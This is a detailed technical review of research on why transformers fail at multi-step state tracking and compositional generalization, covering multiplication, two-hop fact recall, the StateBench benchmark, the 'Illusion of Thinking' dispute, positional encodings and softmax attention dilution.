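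Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared a small transformer that had failed to learn four-digit by four-digit multiplication with one that had succeeded. They write the calculation column by column, numbering the digits from the right and starting at 0:

s_k = sum of a_i · b_j over all i + j = k

ĉ_k = s_k + ⌊ĉ_(k−1) / 10⌋

Here a_i and b_j are digits of the two numbers, and ĉ_k is the running sum, consisting of the column's own products and the carry from the column before. The digit to write is the remainder of ĉ_k after division by 10. For 23 × 47:

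| Column k | Products | Running sum ĉ_k | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3×7 = 21 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2×7 + 3×4 = 26 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 2×4 = 8 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second formula is an update rule, and the running sum is the only result that later columns need from earlier ones. But the products in each column use digits from many positions in both numbers, so multiplication requires both a running state and lookup of the input digits.

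The models had two layers with four attention heads each and were trained on 80,800 problems. All digits were written in reverse order, so that carries moved in the same direction as the writing. After standard training, about 1% of the models' answers were correct. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

Accuracy was also about 1% on the training problems. GPT-3 in *Faith and Fate* did well on familiar sizes, but this model never learned the task, so its failure isn't out-of-distribution. Not every model fails, since Bai and colleagues mention an earlier fine-tuned model with two billion parameters that reached 95%.

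The model got about 81% of the individual digits right, and the order in which it learned them suggests why it got stuck. It quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, but never the four in between. The rightmost digits depend on few products, while the fourth from the right already depends on ten. The leading digit is fairly easy to guess from the leading digits of the two numbers. Dziri and colleagues had predicted from the statistics of multiplication that models would learn these relationships at both ends of the answer.

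Two changes to training each solved the problem. In the first, called implicit chain of thought, the model began with examples that included the partial products and running sums. The researchers then deleted eight more tokens of this working in each epoch until only the question and answer were left. The model reached 100% accuracy. In the second, the model never saw any written working. Instead, the training loss included the error of a linear readout that predicted ĉ_k for each digit from two attention heads in the upper layer. Accuracy rose to 99%.

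The second repair comes close to the direct test of the hypothesis proposed at the start, because it changed only the pressure to represent the running sum and kept the architecture, task and input format the same. It shows that the fault was in the training objective, since the same two layers could perform the task once the loss rewarded representing that sum. But the repair required knowing in advance which quantity the model should represent, and the tests covered only numbers of the size used in training.

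The successful model also doesn't carry the sum from digit to digit. Heads in its first layer each attend to a pair of digits and store information about their product at an earlier position, often that of an unrelated token. When the model writes a digit, heads in the second layer collect the products it needs. A probe can read the running sum there much more accurately than in the failed model. But the sum forms in the last layer, so the next position cannot attend to it. Only the written digit is passed on, and the model has to rebuild the carry from the stored products. The model therefore has a compact state, but it computes that state from organized memory instead of updating it step by step.

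*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the distances between digits arise from writing a two-dimensional calculation as a single line, and so aren't the real difficulty. If the digit products are arranged in a grid, a network with 321 parameters can multiply by repeatedly applying one local operation. This solution combines a suitable layout with a repeated update, as does the memory grid in Potapov's mazes, so we can't tell from it which matters more.

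The same problem can occur within a single large written step. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a six-layer model split products such as 983 × 43 into parts and got the single-digit facts and zeros right. It then had to add up to nine terms without writing running totals, and scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. The paper attributes this failure to a lack of depth. But Bai and colleagues' two-layer model combined at least as many products for its later digits, so training or the format could equally be the cause.

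### Two facts in one question

Other composition tasks require a model to combine facts stored in its weights. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", a model has to identify Michelle and then recall her year of birth, 1964. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Michelle is the bridge between the two facts.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on facts about an invented world. One version had 2,000 entities with 20 random relations each, for a total of 40,000 facts. The training data contained every fact on its own and many two-hop questions, but the questions used only 95% of the facts.

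The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point, it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions built from the 95%. Its accuracy on these questions kept rising with further training and was almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. On questions built from the remaining 5%, its accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

The late success makes sense if we count what the weights have to store. Training included nine two-hop answers for every fact, so memorizing everything takes ten entries per fact. Looking up the two facts in turn takes at most two entries per fact, one for each hop. Training favours the solution that stores less in the long run, and it reached it faster when Wang and colleagues raised the ratio of two-hop questions to facts or penalized large weights more strongly. Adding more data at the same ratio did not change how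 the model generalized.

To explain the failure, the researchers used activation patching and read intermediate vectors as if they were final outputs. The first five layers look up the first fact and store the bridge, which the last three use to look up the second fact. The upper layers must therefore contain any fact needed for the second hop, and training puts a fact there only if some training question uses it as the second hop. With the 5%, the model still found the correct bridge by layer 5, but the upper layers did not contain the next fact.

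So the model had the right intermediate state and could not continue from it. Answering a two-hop question means applying one function twice:

bridge = f(first entity, first relation)

answer = f(bridge, second relation)

The transformer had learned two versions of f, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers, and the upper version covered fewer facts. When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share the weights of the first four, the model began to answer questions about the 5% correctly, although much later than other questions. The ordinary model lacked a single update rule. Recurrent networks reuse their weights by design, but transformers can too, as in the looped models that Jung and colleagues trained on ball swaps.

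A comparison task supports this account. The model had to identify which of two entities had the higher value of an attribute such as age. This also requires two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other. The model retrieved both values in parallel in its lower layers, and it did generalize to facts it had never used in a comparison.

In a harder version, the training data withheld some entities' attribute values and gave only comparisons with other entities. The transformer inferred most of the missing values without being told to, compressing dozens of scattered comparisons into one value per entity, and got 99.3% of new comparisons right. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4-Turbo, both since superseded, received the facts as text and scored at most 37.3%, where guessing gives 33.3%. The comparison is uneven because these models had no training on the facts, but the transformer's result shows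 that a transformer can compress facts stored in its weights even if it does not compress its context.

### Recombining parts that training showed to be interchangeable

A model can only learn that two parts play the same role if its data give some sign of it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, turn this idea into a precise prediction, which they call coverage. Suppose the training data contain these four-letter examples:

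- A B followed by C gives P
- D E followed by C gives P
- A B followed by F gives Q

A B and D E lead to the same result in the one context they share. A learner that treats them as interchangeable can predict that D E followed by F gives Q. Coverage is the set of inputs that can be reached from the training examples through such substitutions. A stricter version, k-coverage, requires at least k shared contexts before two parts count as interchangeable.

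They tested this on functions of three tokens with a hidden intermediate value b:

b = f1(x1, x2), answer = f2(b, x3)

Both functions were random tables, so there was no arithmetic or other regularity to exploit. With 50 possible tokens, 5,000 examples were enough to cover every test input that used known table entries. But a GPT-2-style model trained on 10,000 examples learned inputs with few shared contexts slowly and poorly, and did much better on those with many. Pairs of tokens with the same b formed tight clusters in its activations, and the clusters were tighter where there was more evidence. The model stayed at chance on inputs outside coverage, because no learner can infer an entry in a random table without seeing it used.

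For n possible tokens, Chang and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind needs on the order of n^c examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of distinct tokens required almost five times as many examples. The number of possible three-token inputs grows eightfold, so the model does generalize, but it needs a lot of data to do so. GPT-2 models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters had the same exponent. Mamba, which has a fixed-size state, also fell within the predicted range. Unlimited access to past tokens therefore can't be why these tasks need so much data, although three tokens are too few to test the limits of Mamba's memory.

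Performance was worse when the middle token, x2, affected the answer both directly and through the intermediate value b. The transformer failed on new combinations even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible ones. After 36,000 epochs it reached 96% accuracy, but its activations grouped inputs by b and x2 together, with no common representation of b across values of x2. Mamba and the largest GPT-2 had the same problem.

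The split is correct by the test for equivalent histories, although Chang and colleagues regard it as a failure to form the true intermediate state. Two pairs with the same b but different middle tokens lead to different answers, so a sufficient summary has to include both values. A model can have a compact state and still use it inefficiently. This one doesn't represent the two values separately, so it can't transfer what it learns about b from one middle token to another.

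Writing out b before the answer reduced the data needed. For a three-step task, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. Writing out b did not fully solve the problem with the middle token.

Coverage limits generalization by substitution, and Chang and colleagues designed the random tables to exclude other ways of generalizing. The two they name are using a general property of a function, such as a + b = b + a, and reusing the same operation at different steps. Wang and colleagues' model with shared weights is an example of reuse. It answered questions about facts that had never appeared in combination, so substitution alone could not have produced the answers.

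### Whether more data and larger models are enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) reached a more optimistic result in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. Each of their tasks combines a few modules from a fixed set. Each module is a table of weights, and the weighted sum of the chosen tables defines a small network that the model must imitate. They trained plain feed-forward networks on some combinations and tested them on others.

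Generalization improved with the number of training tasks and, given enough data, with model size. Transformers made better use of additional tasks than the plain networks did. The number of combinations needed in training grew more slowly than the number of possible ones. Results were similar whether the model received a list of the modules, an instruction in words or a few examples of the task. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can solve such tasks with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorizing every combination takes exponentially many.

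A larger model has more room to memorize, so this result is evidence against the view that composition requires built-in structure. But it required that every module occur in training and that no group of modules appear only with each other. If A always occurs with B, and C always with D, the data don't determine how A combines with C. Modules that were rare in training also caused failures, but unusually common ones did not.

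The two accounts therefore agree that suitable data is needed. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* treats this kind of coverage as a matter of degree, from evenly sampled combinations to ones where a part never appears in some position, and extends its tests to Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that in vision models, too, a greater variety of combinations helps where more data alone does not.

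The studies disagree about whether increasing model size helps. Chang and colleagues' larger models needed no less data than their smaller ones. This may be because random tables have no common structure to discover, whereas Redhardt and colleagues' modules combine by simple addition. *COGITAO* (2025) used visual puzzles to test whether scaling helps and found no noticeable gain between one million and 25 million parameters. With 100,000 training examples and such small models, it can't rule out a gain at larger scale.

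In Redhardt and colleagues' main experiments, a network combines modules by addition, so their order doesn't matter. It can combine them all at once without keeping a running state, because no step depends on the result of another. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about long multiplication or two-hop questions.

They also found that a linear probe could identify which modules a task used from the activations of networks that generalized well, but did so less reliably for networks that generalized poorly. Some of the failing networks received a plain list of the modules but lost this information in their deeper layers. However, a good representation is not sufficient for generalization. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) points to earlier models that had compositional representations but did not behave compositionally. Wang and colleagues'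 transformer similarly represented the correct bridge but gave the wrong answer.

### Which failures concern running state

How to fix a multi-step failure depends on whether the model represents the intermediate result. If it doesn't, training it to do so should help. If it does but the next step fails, the model needs the right facts or operations at that point, or more varied examples of how the parts combine.

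| Failure | Was the intermediate result present? | What helped | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication after standard training | Not accurately | Training to predict the running sum | Missing state |
| Two-hop questions with facts never used in combination | Yes, in the middle layers | Sharing weights between layers | Facts missing where the second hop needs them |
| Random tables with few shared contexts | Only weakly | More combinations in training | Coverage |
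| Larger multiplications after training on written steps | Yes, in the text, though often with errors | Longer training did not help | Unclear |

Of the four studies, only the multiplication study clearly involves a missing running state, and its model failed on its own training data. The two-hop failure is out-of-distribution and involves the architecture, but the relevant feature is the separate weights at each depth, not access to past tokens. The failures on larger multiplications could come from unfamiliar positions, accumulated errors or a tendency to ignore the written steps. Researchers could test the last explanation by changing an intermediate result in the model's working and checking whether the final answer changes.

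## State tracking in pretrained and frontier models

Experiments on small networks trained to track state don't show how well general language models do it, and many of the large models in earlier studies are now out of date. In November 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduced the StateBench benchmark and used it to test small networks trained for the task, open pretrained models and recent proprietary models.

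### Four versions of one problem

Each StateBench problem gives starting values to 2 to 16 variables, then changes them with 8 to 64,000 assignments. The model has to find the final values. The researchers first generate a problem at the hardest level, which mixes swaps with assignments of new constants. Each swap takes three assignments and a spare variable. They then rewrite its assignments to get the three easier levels.

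Suppose a is 4, b is 9 and the spare variable t is 1, with arithmetic modulo 100. The four versions of one swap are:

| Level | Three assignments | Final a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | t = a; a = b; b = t | 9 and 4 |
| Self-increment | t = t + 3; a = a + 5; b = b + 95 | 9 and 4 |
| Overwrite | t = 4; a = 9; b = 4 | 9 and 4 |
| Write once | t = 1; a = 4; b = 9 | 4 and 9 |

At the write-once level, every assignment repeats the variable's starting value, so any mention of the variable gives the answer. The other three levels have the same requirements as in the hierarchy described earlier. The assignments occur in the same places in all four versions, so length is unlikely to explain differences in score between levels.

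The two harder levels are also far more sensitive. In the median problem, changing a variable's value would alter the final answer at about 75% of the steps, compared with 8% at the easier levels. Programs in CruxEval, a collection of Python functions with known inputs and outputs, clustered at very high and very low sensitivity on the same measure, so the harder kind of tracking occurs in ordinary code.

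Each problem comes in six text formats: program code, spreadsheet instructions, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured status lights, and "magic numbers" hidden in an unrelated essay. The essay format imitates RULER, a test of how well models handle long inputs.

### Small models trained on the benchmark

The researchers trained transformers, Gated DeltaNets and hybrids of the two, each with 275 million parameters, from scratch on problems with 8 to 256 assignments. They then tested the models on problems with up to 64,000 assignments.

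| Model | Write once and overwrite | Self-increment | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position codes | Learned, but worse as soon as inputs exceed the training length | Fails beyond the training length | Not fully learned |
| Transformer, rotary position codes | Learned, and holds to about 10 times the training length | Fails beyond the training length | Not fully learned |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | Perfect at every length | Perfect at every length | Learned, but worse as soon as inputs exceed the training length |
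| Gated DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | Perfect at every length | Perfect at every length | Learned, and holds to about 10 times the training length |

The hybrids behaved like the Gated DeltaNets they contained, with near-perfect scores on the three easier levels.

These results favour a built-in running state, but the transformers' failures have more than one cause. The write-once task needs no updates, and transformers can in theory solve it at every length, so their errors there must come from what they learned about finding a token in a long input. On the swap task they failed even at the training lengths, so they had not learned the task in the first place. An associative scan covers 256 changes in eight rounds, so the theory about unlimited lengths does not obviously explain this failure. Every model trained on an amount of data chosen to suit its size, and Ebrahimi and colleagues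 found that transformers need far more data than recurrent networks for this type of task.

Within the swap level, all models did worse on more sensitive problems. Training on the problems in order of increasing sensitivity helped only the transformer with rotary position codes, and only slightly.

### Pretrained models at chance

Pretrained models did much worse than these results suggest. The researchers tested two open seven-billion-parameter models, the transformer Olmo-3 and its counterpart Olmo-3-Hybrid, along with smaller models of all three architectures trained on the same text. The models had to pick the correct final state from five options, so guessing gives 20%. The researchers reported each model's score on its best format.

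Nearly all the models did well at the write-once level. At the overwrite level, the seven-billion-parameter models reached only about 90% accuracy, and did worse on inputs longer than the 8,000 tokens used in most of their training. At the swap level, every model scored no better than chance, whatever the input length.

The hybrids' recurrent layers allow negative eigenvalues, so they can in principle handle any number of swaps. A 275-million-parameter hybrid of this kind did learn the swap task when trained directly on the benchmark, though its accuracy broke down on inputs far longer than those in training. The pretrained hybrids evidently did not learn to use this ability, which counts against the idea that access to all past tokens is the only obstacle. They also have attention layers and could have learned to rely on those, but the 275-million-parameter Gated DeltaNet, which has no attention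 layers, also scored at chance.

The mathematical limit on transformers can't explain the chance-level scores on short inputs with two or four variables, because a fixed-depth transformer can in theory track swaps among up to four objects.

Small models were almost perfect on write-once problems in the RULER format but close to chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet instructions. The larger models also coped better with longer inputs in the RULER format. The state and its changes are identical in both formats, so much of a model's score on a single-format test may reflect how easily it reads the sentences.

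### Frontier models and the effect of output limits

The researchers then gave StateBench to four recent proprietary models: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. These models had to write out the final values themselves. All four did well on the write-once and overwrite levels, but their performance fell to chance on the self-increment and swap levels once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

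Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the full architectures of these models, so nobody outside the companies can attribute the result to attention. The paper also does not report the reasoning effort or output limit for these runs, and both affect the results. Lee (2026) reran parts of the benchmark in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, with 30 problems per test and a limit of 16,384 output tokens. Some runs had a limit of 65,536 tokens and a high effort setting, and in others the models could write and run a program.

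| Model, level and input length | Correct, 16,384 tokens | Cut off by the limit | Correct, 65,536 tokens | Correct with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, self-increment, 32K | 17 | 13 | not given | 30 |
| Opus 5.5, swap, 32K | 4 | 24 | not given | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, self-increment, 32K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swap, 32K | 0 | 4 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, self-increment, 16K | 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
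| GPT-6 Luna, swap, 16K | 2 | 0 | 2 | 24 |

Opus 5.5 solved every self-increment problem it finished, so its score of 17 out of 30 reflects the output limit, not its ability to track state. GPT-6 Sol and Luna nearly always finished but were nearly always wrong, even with four times the output limit. For these two models, the weakness StateBench found appears to be real.

Lee also gave the models the text in short chunks, asked them only to list the changes in each, and had an external program apply the changes in order. In all six tests, 29 or 30 of the 30 answers were correct, so the models can read the individual changes. The problem is more likely to be combining them, though using short chunks also removes the need to search a long input. Lee developed this method and so has a stake in the comparison.

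Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models have since appeared, and nobody seems to have published StateBench scores for them by early December 2026. The closest substitute is a test in which Lee gave ten models documents about five people who swap rooms 1,000 times. There were only five documents, and the model had to get all five people's rooms right without using tools:

| Models | Documents correct, out of 5 |
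|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 |

Several current models can clearly track a thousand changes in the task that most of the theory treats as hardest. One of the documents, though, happened to end with everyone back in their starting rooms, so a model could get it right by ignoring all the swaps. Opus 5.5 typically used about 25,000 tokens of reasoning per document, so a limit of 16,384 tokens would have cut it off. This probably explains most of its poor result on StateBench swaps.

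### Moving the state into the text

Models that succeed at state tracking do so by writing out their work before answering. When Lee made Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, answer immediately, it correctly combined two rearrangements of five items in only 3 of 100 cases. Its wrong answers usually repeated the latest rearrangement. A much smaller Qwen model got 296 of 299 single rearrangements right but only 2 of 299 pairs. Two steps are too few to exhaust either model's layers, so limited depth doesn't explain these failures.

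When Qwen3.8-27B could write out intermediate steps, the number of sequences it got completely right was:

| Rearrangements | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 23 of 25 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 4 |

Here the compact state is in the text, and each update only requires finding the latest arrangement and the next change. But the model must write more as the number of changes grows. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 room swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap. Qwen3.8-27B needed 230 to 250 tokens per change.

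### How reliable written state is

A written state helps only if the model later uses it. Mozer and colleagues note that in the guessing game described earlier, the number 42 was still in Gemini 3's input when the model contradicted it. This is a single transcript, and they add that developers may have trained other models specifically to avoid this mistake.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) tested gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on computing MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls that depended on one another. The model could carry the state through all 196 calls if its earlier reasoning stayed in its context, but failed without that reasoning. It also failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls, when the same text, token for token, appeared in its visible replies instead of the part of the context reserved for reasoning. The model seems to have learned to use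 only the reasoning part as working memory. This must come from training, because the attention mechanism can reach both parts equally well.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), models had to report the state after every change, and their accuracy also fell as the number of changes grew. To test whether the later states were just harder to describe, the researchers skipped some early changes and started the model from the more complicated state those changes would have produced. Accuracy improved, so the number of steps was at least part of the problem. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped only for a limited number of steps.

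Some loss of accuracy is inevitable, because small errors compound even at a constant error rate per step. Errors are especially damaging when a model tracks rearrangements. Each rearrangement can be undone, so two different arrangements stay different under the same later swaps. An early error therefore remains until the end unless a later one cancels it. When one of Lee's systems misread the 278th event in a stream of 43,687, its recorded state was wrong at every later position. In a task that frequently overwrites values, a new value would have erased the mistake.

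Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the decline is steeper than that and reflects a limit of attention itself. Their error model includes a term that grows with the square of the number of steps. Across twelve models, accuracy without tools fell below 50% between 19 and 31 steps. On a permutation task, models that reasoned only in text got 17 to 42% right, while models with tools got 76 to 94%. Fine-tuning on reasoning of the ideal length improved accuracy by less than three percentage points, which they take as evidence that the architecture limits accuracy.

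Lee's results don't fit well with a general ceiling of about 30 steps. Qwen3.8-27B was almost always right at 64 steps, and three proprietary models were right on every document with 1,000 swaps. This might be because the tasks and models differ, and the proprietary models might not be ordinary transformers. More likely, though, the ceiling describes the twelve models under those test conditions, and better training can raise it a lot.

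### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025 there was already a public argument about whether such failures show a basic limit on reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all long superseded.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255. Accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight disks. The models wrote less reasoning as they approached this point, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help, so the difficulty was in carrying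 out the steps. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities beyond a certain complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments and raised three main objections:

- A complete list of moves takes about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 disks. Some models also stopped early and wrote that they did so to keep the answer short.
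- In the River Crossing puzzle, a boat that holds three people cannot carry more than five pairs across under the rules. The study had marked models as wrong for failing to solve larger, impossible versions.
- When asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models answered correctly. This was a small trial.

The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs in a revised version of their paper. They also removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But output limits don't explain the failures on smaller towers. With eight disks, the first illegal or wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255, long before the models reached their output limit. Abbreviating an answer would make it incomplete, but wouldn't introduce a wrong move. Removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's output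 did not prevent the collapse either.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has also since been superseded. They asked the model for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time from the current position, but it still failed from about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. In River Crossing, the model solved most of the solvable puzzles, including one with 100 pairs and up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The difficulty of River Crossing clearly did not come from its length, and failures on it probably reflect problems with search more than with state tracking.

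The Tower of Hanoi is more relevant to the question of state. Its state is tiny, since the positions of ten disks fit into 16 bits. The models had to produce a list of moves, and Lawsen notes that on large puzzles they went straight to this list without writing the position after each move. They therefore had to reconstruct the current position from the earlier moves or work out each move from its place in the sequence. The missing positions can't fully explain the failures, because in the staged version each stage began from a stated position.

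Researchers have since made models do the same puzzle with an explicit state. In one method compared in *LEAD* (2026), the model receives the solution method and the current position, writes one move and the resulting position, and never sees the history. This imposes a compact state and an update rule from outside. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system of language models that completed the puzzle with 20 disks, just over a million moves, without a mistake. According to the paper, an ordinary model with any fixed tendency to err will almost surely fail on a long enough task. Failure to execute hundreds of steps unaided is therefore a real weakness, but it did not turn out to limit what systems built from these models can do.

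### Weak bookkeeping and strong mathematics

Over the same period, models became very good at advanced mathematics. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems from the research group Epoch AI, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists GPT-6 Astra as the leader on mathematics benchmarks. A few weeks later, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, from the same generation as Astra, failed to add up a long series of small numbers.

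We therefore can't infer a model's general reasoning ability from poor state tracking on long inputs. Models can probably recover from errors more easily in mathematics than in state tracking. A false step in a proof often leads to a contradiction that the model can notice and trace back, whereas a wrong arrangement of five people looks just as plausible as the right one, and nothing later in the document reveals the mistake. In mathematics, a model can also choose which results to write down and return to any of them when needed, so unrestricted access to earlier text helps. It can't be that selective when tracking a thousand swaps, because the answer depends on nearly every one of them in order.

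## Explanations that do not rest on missing state

A missing state can't explain every failure described so far. Some transformers had the latest running sum in their own output and still failed on lists twice as long as those in training. Researchers have proposed four other possible causes of such errors. The model may be unable to find the right token in an unfamiliar layout, its attention may spread too thinly over a long input, small errors may add up over many steps, or the training objective may have rewarded a method that never solved the problem.

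### Finding the right token

Attention needs some information about position to tell the third bit of a string from the ninth. There are several common ways to supply it:

- Absolute codes give each position its own vector, so a longer input contains codes that the network never received in training.
- Rotary codes rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that position affects their dot product only through the distance between them.
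- ALiBi lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance, which favours recent tokens.
- T5's relative bias adds a learned number for each distance, with one shared number for all very large distances.

A language model can also work without position codes. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a head that attends to them equally gives the first token a weight of 1/t at position t, and the network can compute t from that weight.

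In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared these five options on ten tasks, including copying, addition and parity. They trained models with 107 million parameters from scratch, mostly on inputs of up to 20 items, and tested them on up to 40. Nearly all the models were close to perfect at the training lengths. On longer inputs, the models without position codes ranked best overall, T5's bias came close, ALiBi was in the middle, and rotary and absolute codes did badly. Only the position scheme differed between the models, so it must cause part of the failure. But the best-ranked scheme may still fail. Altabaa and colleagues found that different tasks need different schemes, and none of the nine they tested fixed the failure on parity.

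In *Your Context Is Not an Array*, Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024) ran the experiment that best isolates the problem. They fine-tuned small pretrained language models to read a whole string of bits and then write its running parity. The model always has the state it needs, because the last token is the previous parity, but it has to find the next input bit further back. The training strings had 10 to 20 bits and the test strings had up to 60. On the longer strings, models that wrote the running parity were barely more accurate than models that gave only the final answer.

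Two changes each made one of these models, BLOOMZ-560M, perfect up to 60 bits. One put each bit directly before its parity, so that the model no longer had to search for it. The other left the layout alone but put a random word before each input bit and the same word before the matching parity:

| Format | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain | 1 0 1, then 1 1 0 |
| With matching words | cat 1 dog 0 sun 1, then cat 1 dog 1 sun 0 |

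The model can now find the second bit by looking for the marker "dog" instead of counting positions. Markers that didn't match between input and output failed, as did a single repeated marker and ordinary numbering, which introduces unfamiliar numbers on longer strings. Without markers, the model stopped attending to the correct bit right after the 20th output, the longest length in training. The current parity was available throughout, so missing state can't have caused the failure.

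Liu and colleagues had also placed each input next to its state, but this didn't help their transformers until they added a recency bias. BLOOMZ already has this bias because it uses ALiBi, but Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic got similar results with two models that don't. Pretraining may explain the difference. When they trained BLOOMZ from random weights, the matching words no longer helped, perhaps because the model had not learned from ordinary text to step from a familiar word to its neighbour.

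A longer input contains both new positions and new distances between tokens, and the new distances alone can cause failures. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) kept every input at 256 tokens so that no position was new. They trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. Accuracy fell at unfamiliar delays, fastest with rotary codes and slowest without position codes, although small models without codes had trouble even with familiar delays.

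Rotary codes did well in another test. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on a shift task, in which it had to output the token from three places back, using inputs of up to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, the model with rotary codes was still perfect, while the one with learned absolute codes fell to 37%. The two results are consistent if rotary codes mainly support lookups at a fixed distance, which is how *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) summarises recent work on them. Unlike the shift task, which always looks three places back, copying at a new delay requires a new distance.

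Nevermann and Gros point out that a model could recall the ten tokens after any delay if it stored them in a cache. Ten tokens are a compact state, so their experiment doesn't count against the missing-state explanation in the way the parity experiment does. The transformer fails because it gets the distance wrong, but it needs the distance only because it looks the tokens up instead of carrying them forward.

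Problems with position can also be reduced without adding a state. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) draws the position codes for each training sequence at random from a much larger range and keeps them in order, so the model has already seen the codes that appear in longer test inputs. This considerably improved accuracy on sequences of up to 500 tokens for models trained on at most 40.

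Position doesn't explain failures on inputs with a familiar layout. The four-digit multiplication model failed on problems it was trained on, and the taxi-route models failed after a single detour, which doesn't necessarily make a route longer.

### Attention that spreads too thinly

Attention weights always add up to one, so every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one relevant token scores δ higher than each of n competitors. The standard formula for attention weights, called softmax, gives the relevant token a weight of

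e^δ / (e^δ + n)

Unless δ grows, this weight falls towards zero as n increases. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores in each attention head of Gemma 2B, a small open model, on about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.69 and reached 14.78 in the sharpest head. With these gaps, the largest weight one token can have is:

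| Competitors | Average gap (5.69) | Largest gap (14.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 96% |

Veličković and colleagues prove that this dilution eventually affects every attention head that covers the whole input, if the vocabulary is finite and the network is an ordinary stack of softmax attention and continuous feed-forward layers. A finite vocabulary limits how large the scores can get, so no fixed set of weights can keep increasing the gap as the input grows. The theorem doesn't give the length at which this becomes a problem. The table shows that this length depends heavily on the head, and a head with the largest gap could still pick out one token among 100,000.

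They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The training sets had at most 16 items. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy was:

| Items | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6% | 89.7% | 53.8% | 12.4% |
| With sharpened attention | 98.6% | 89.9% | 57.7% | 14.0% |

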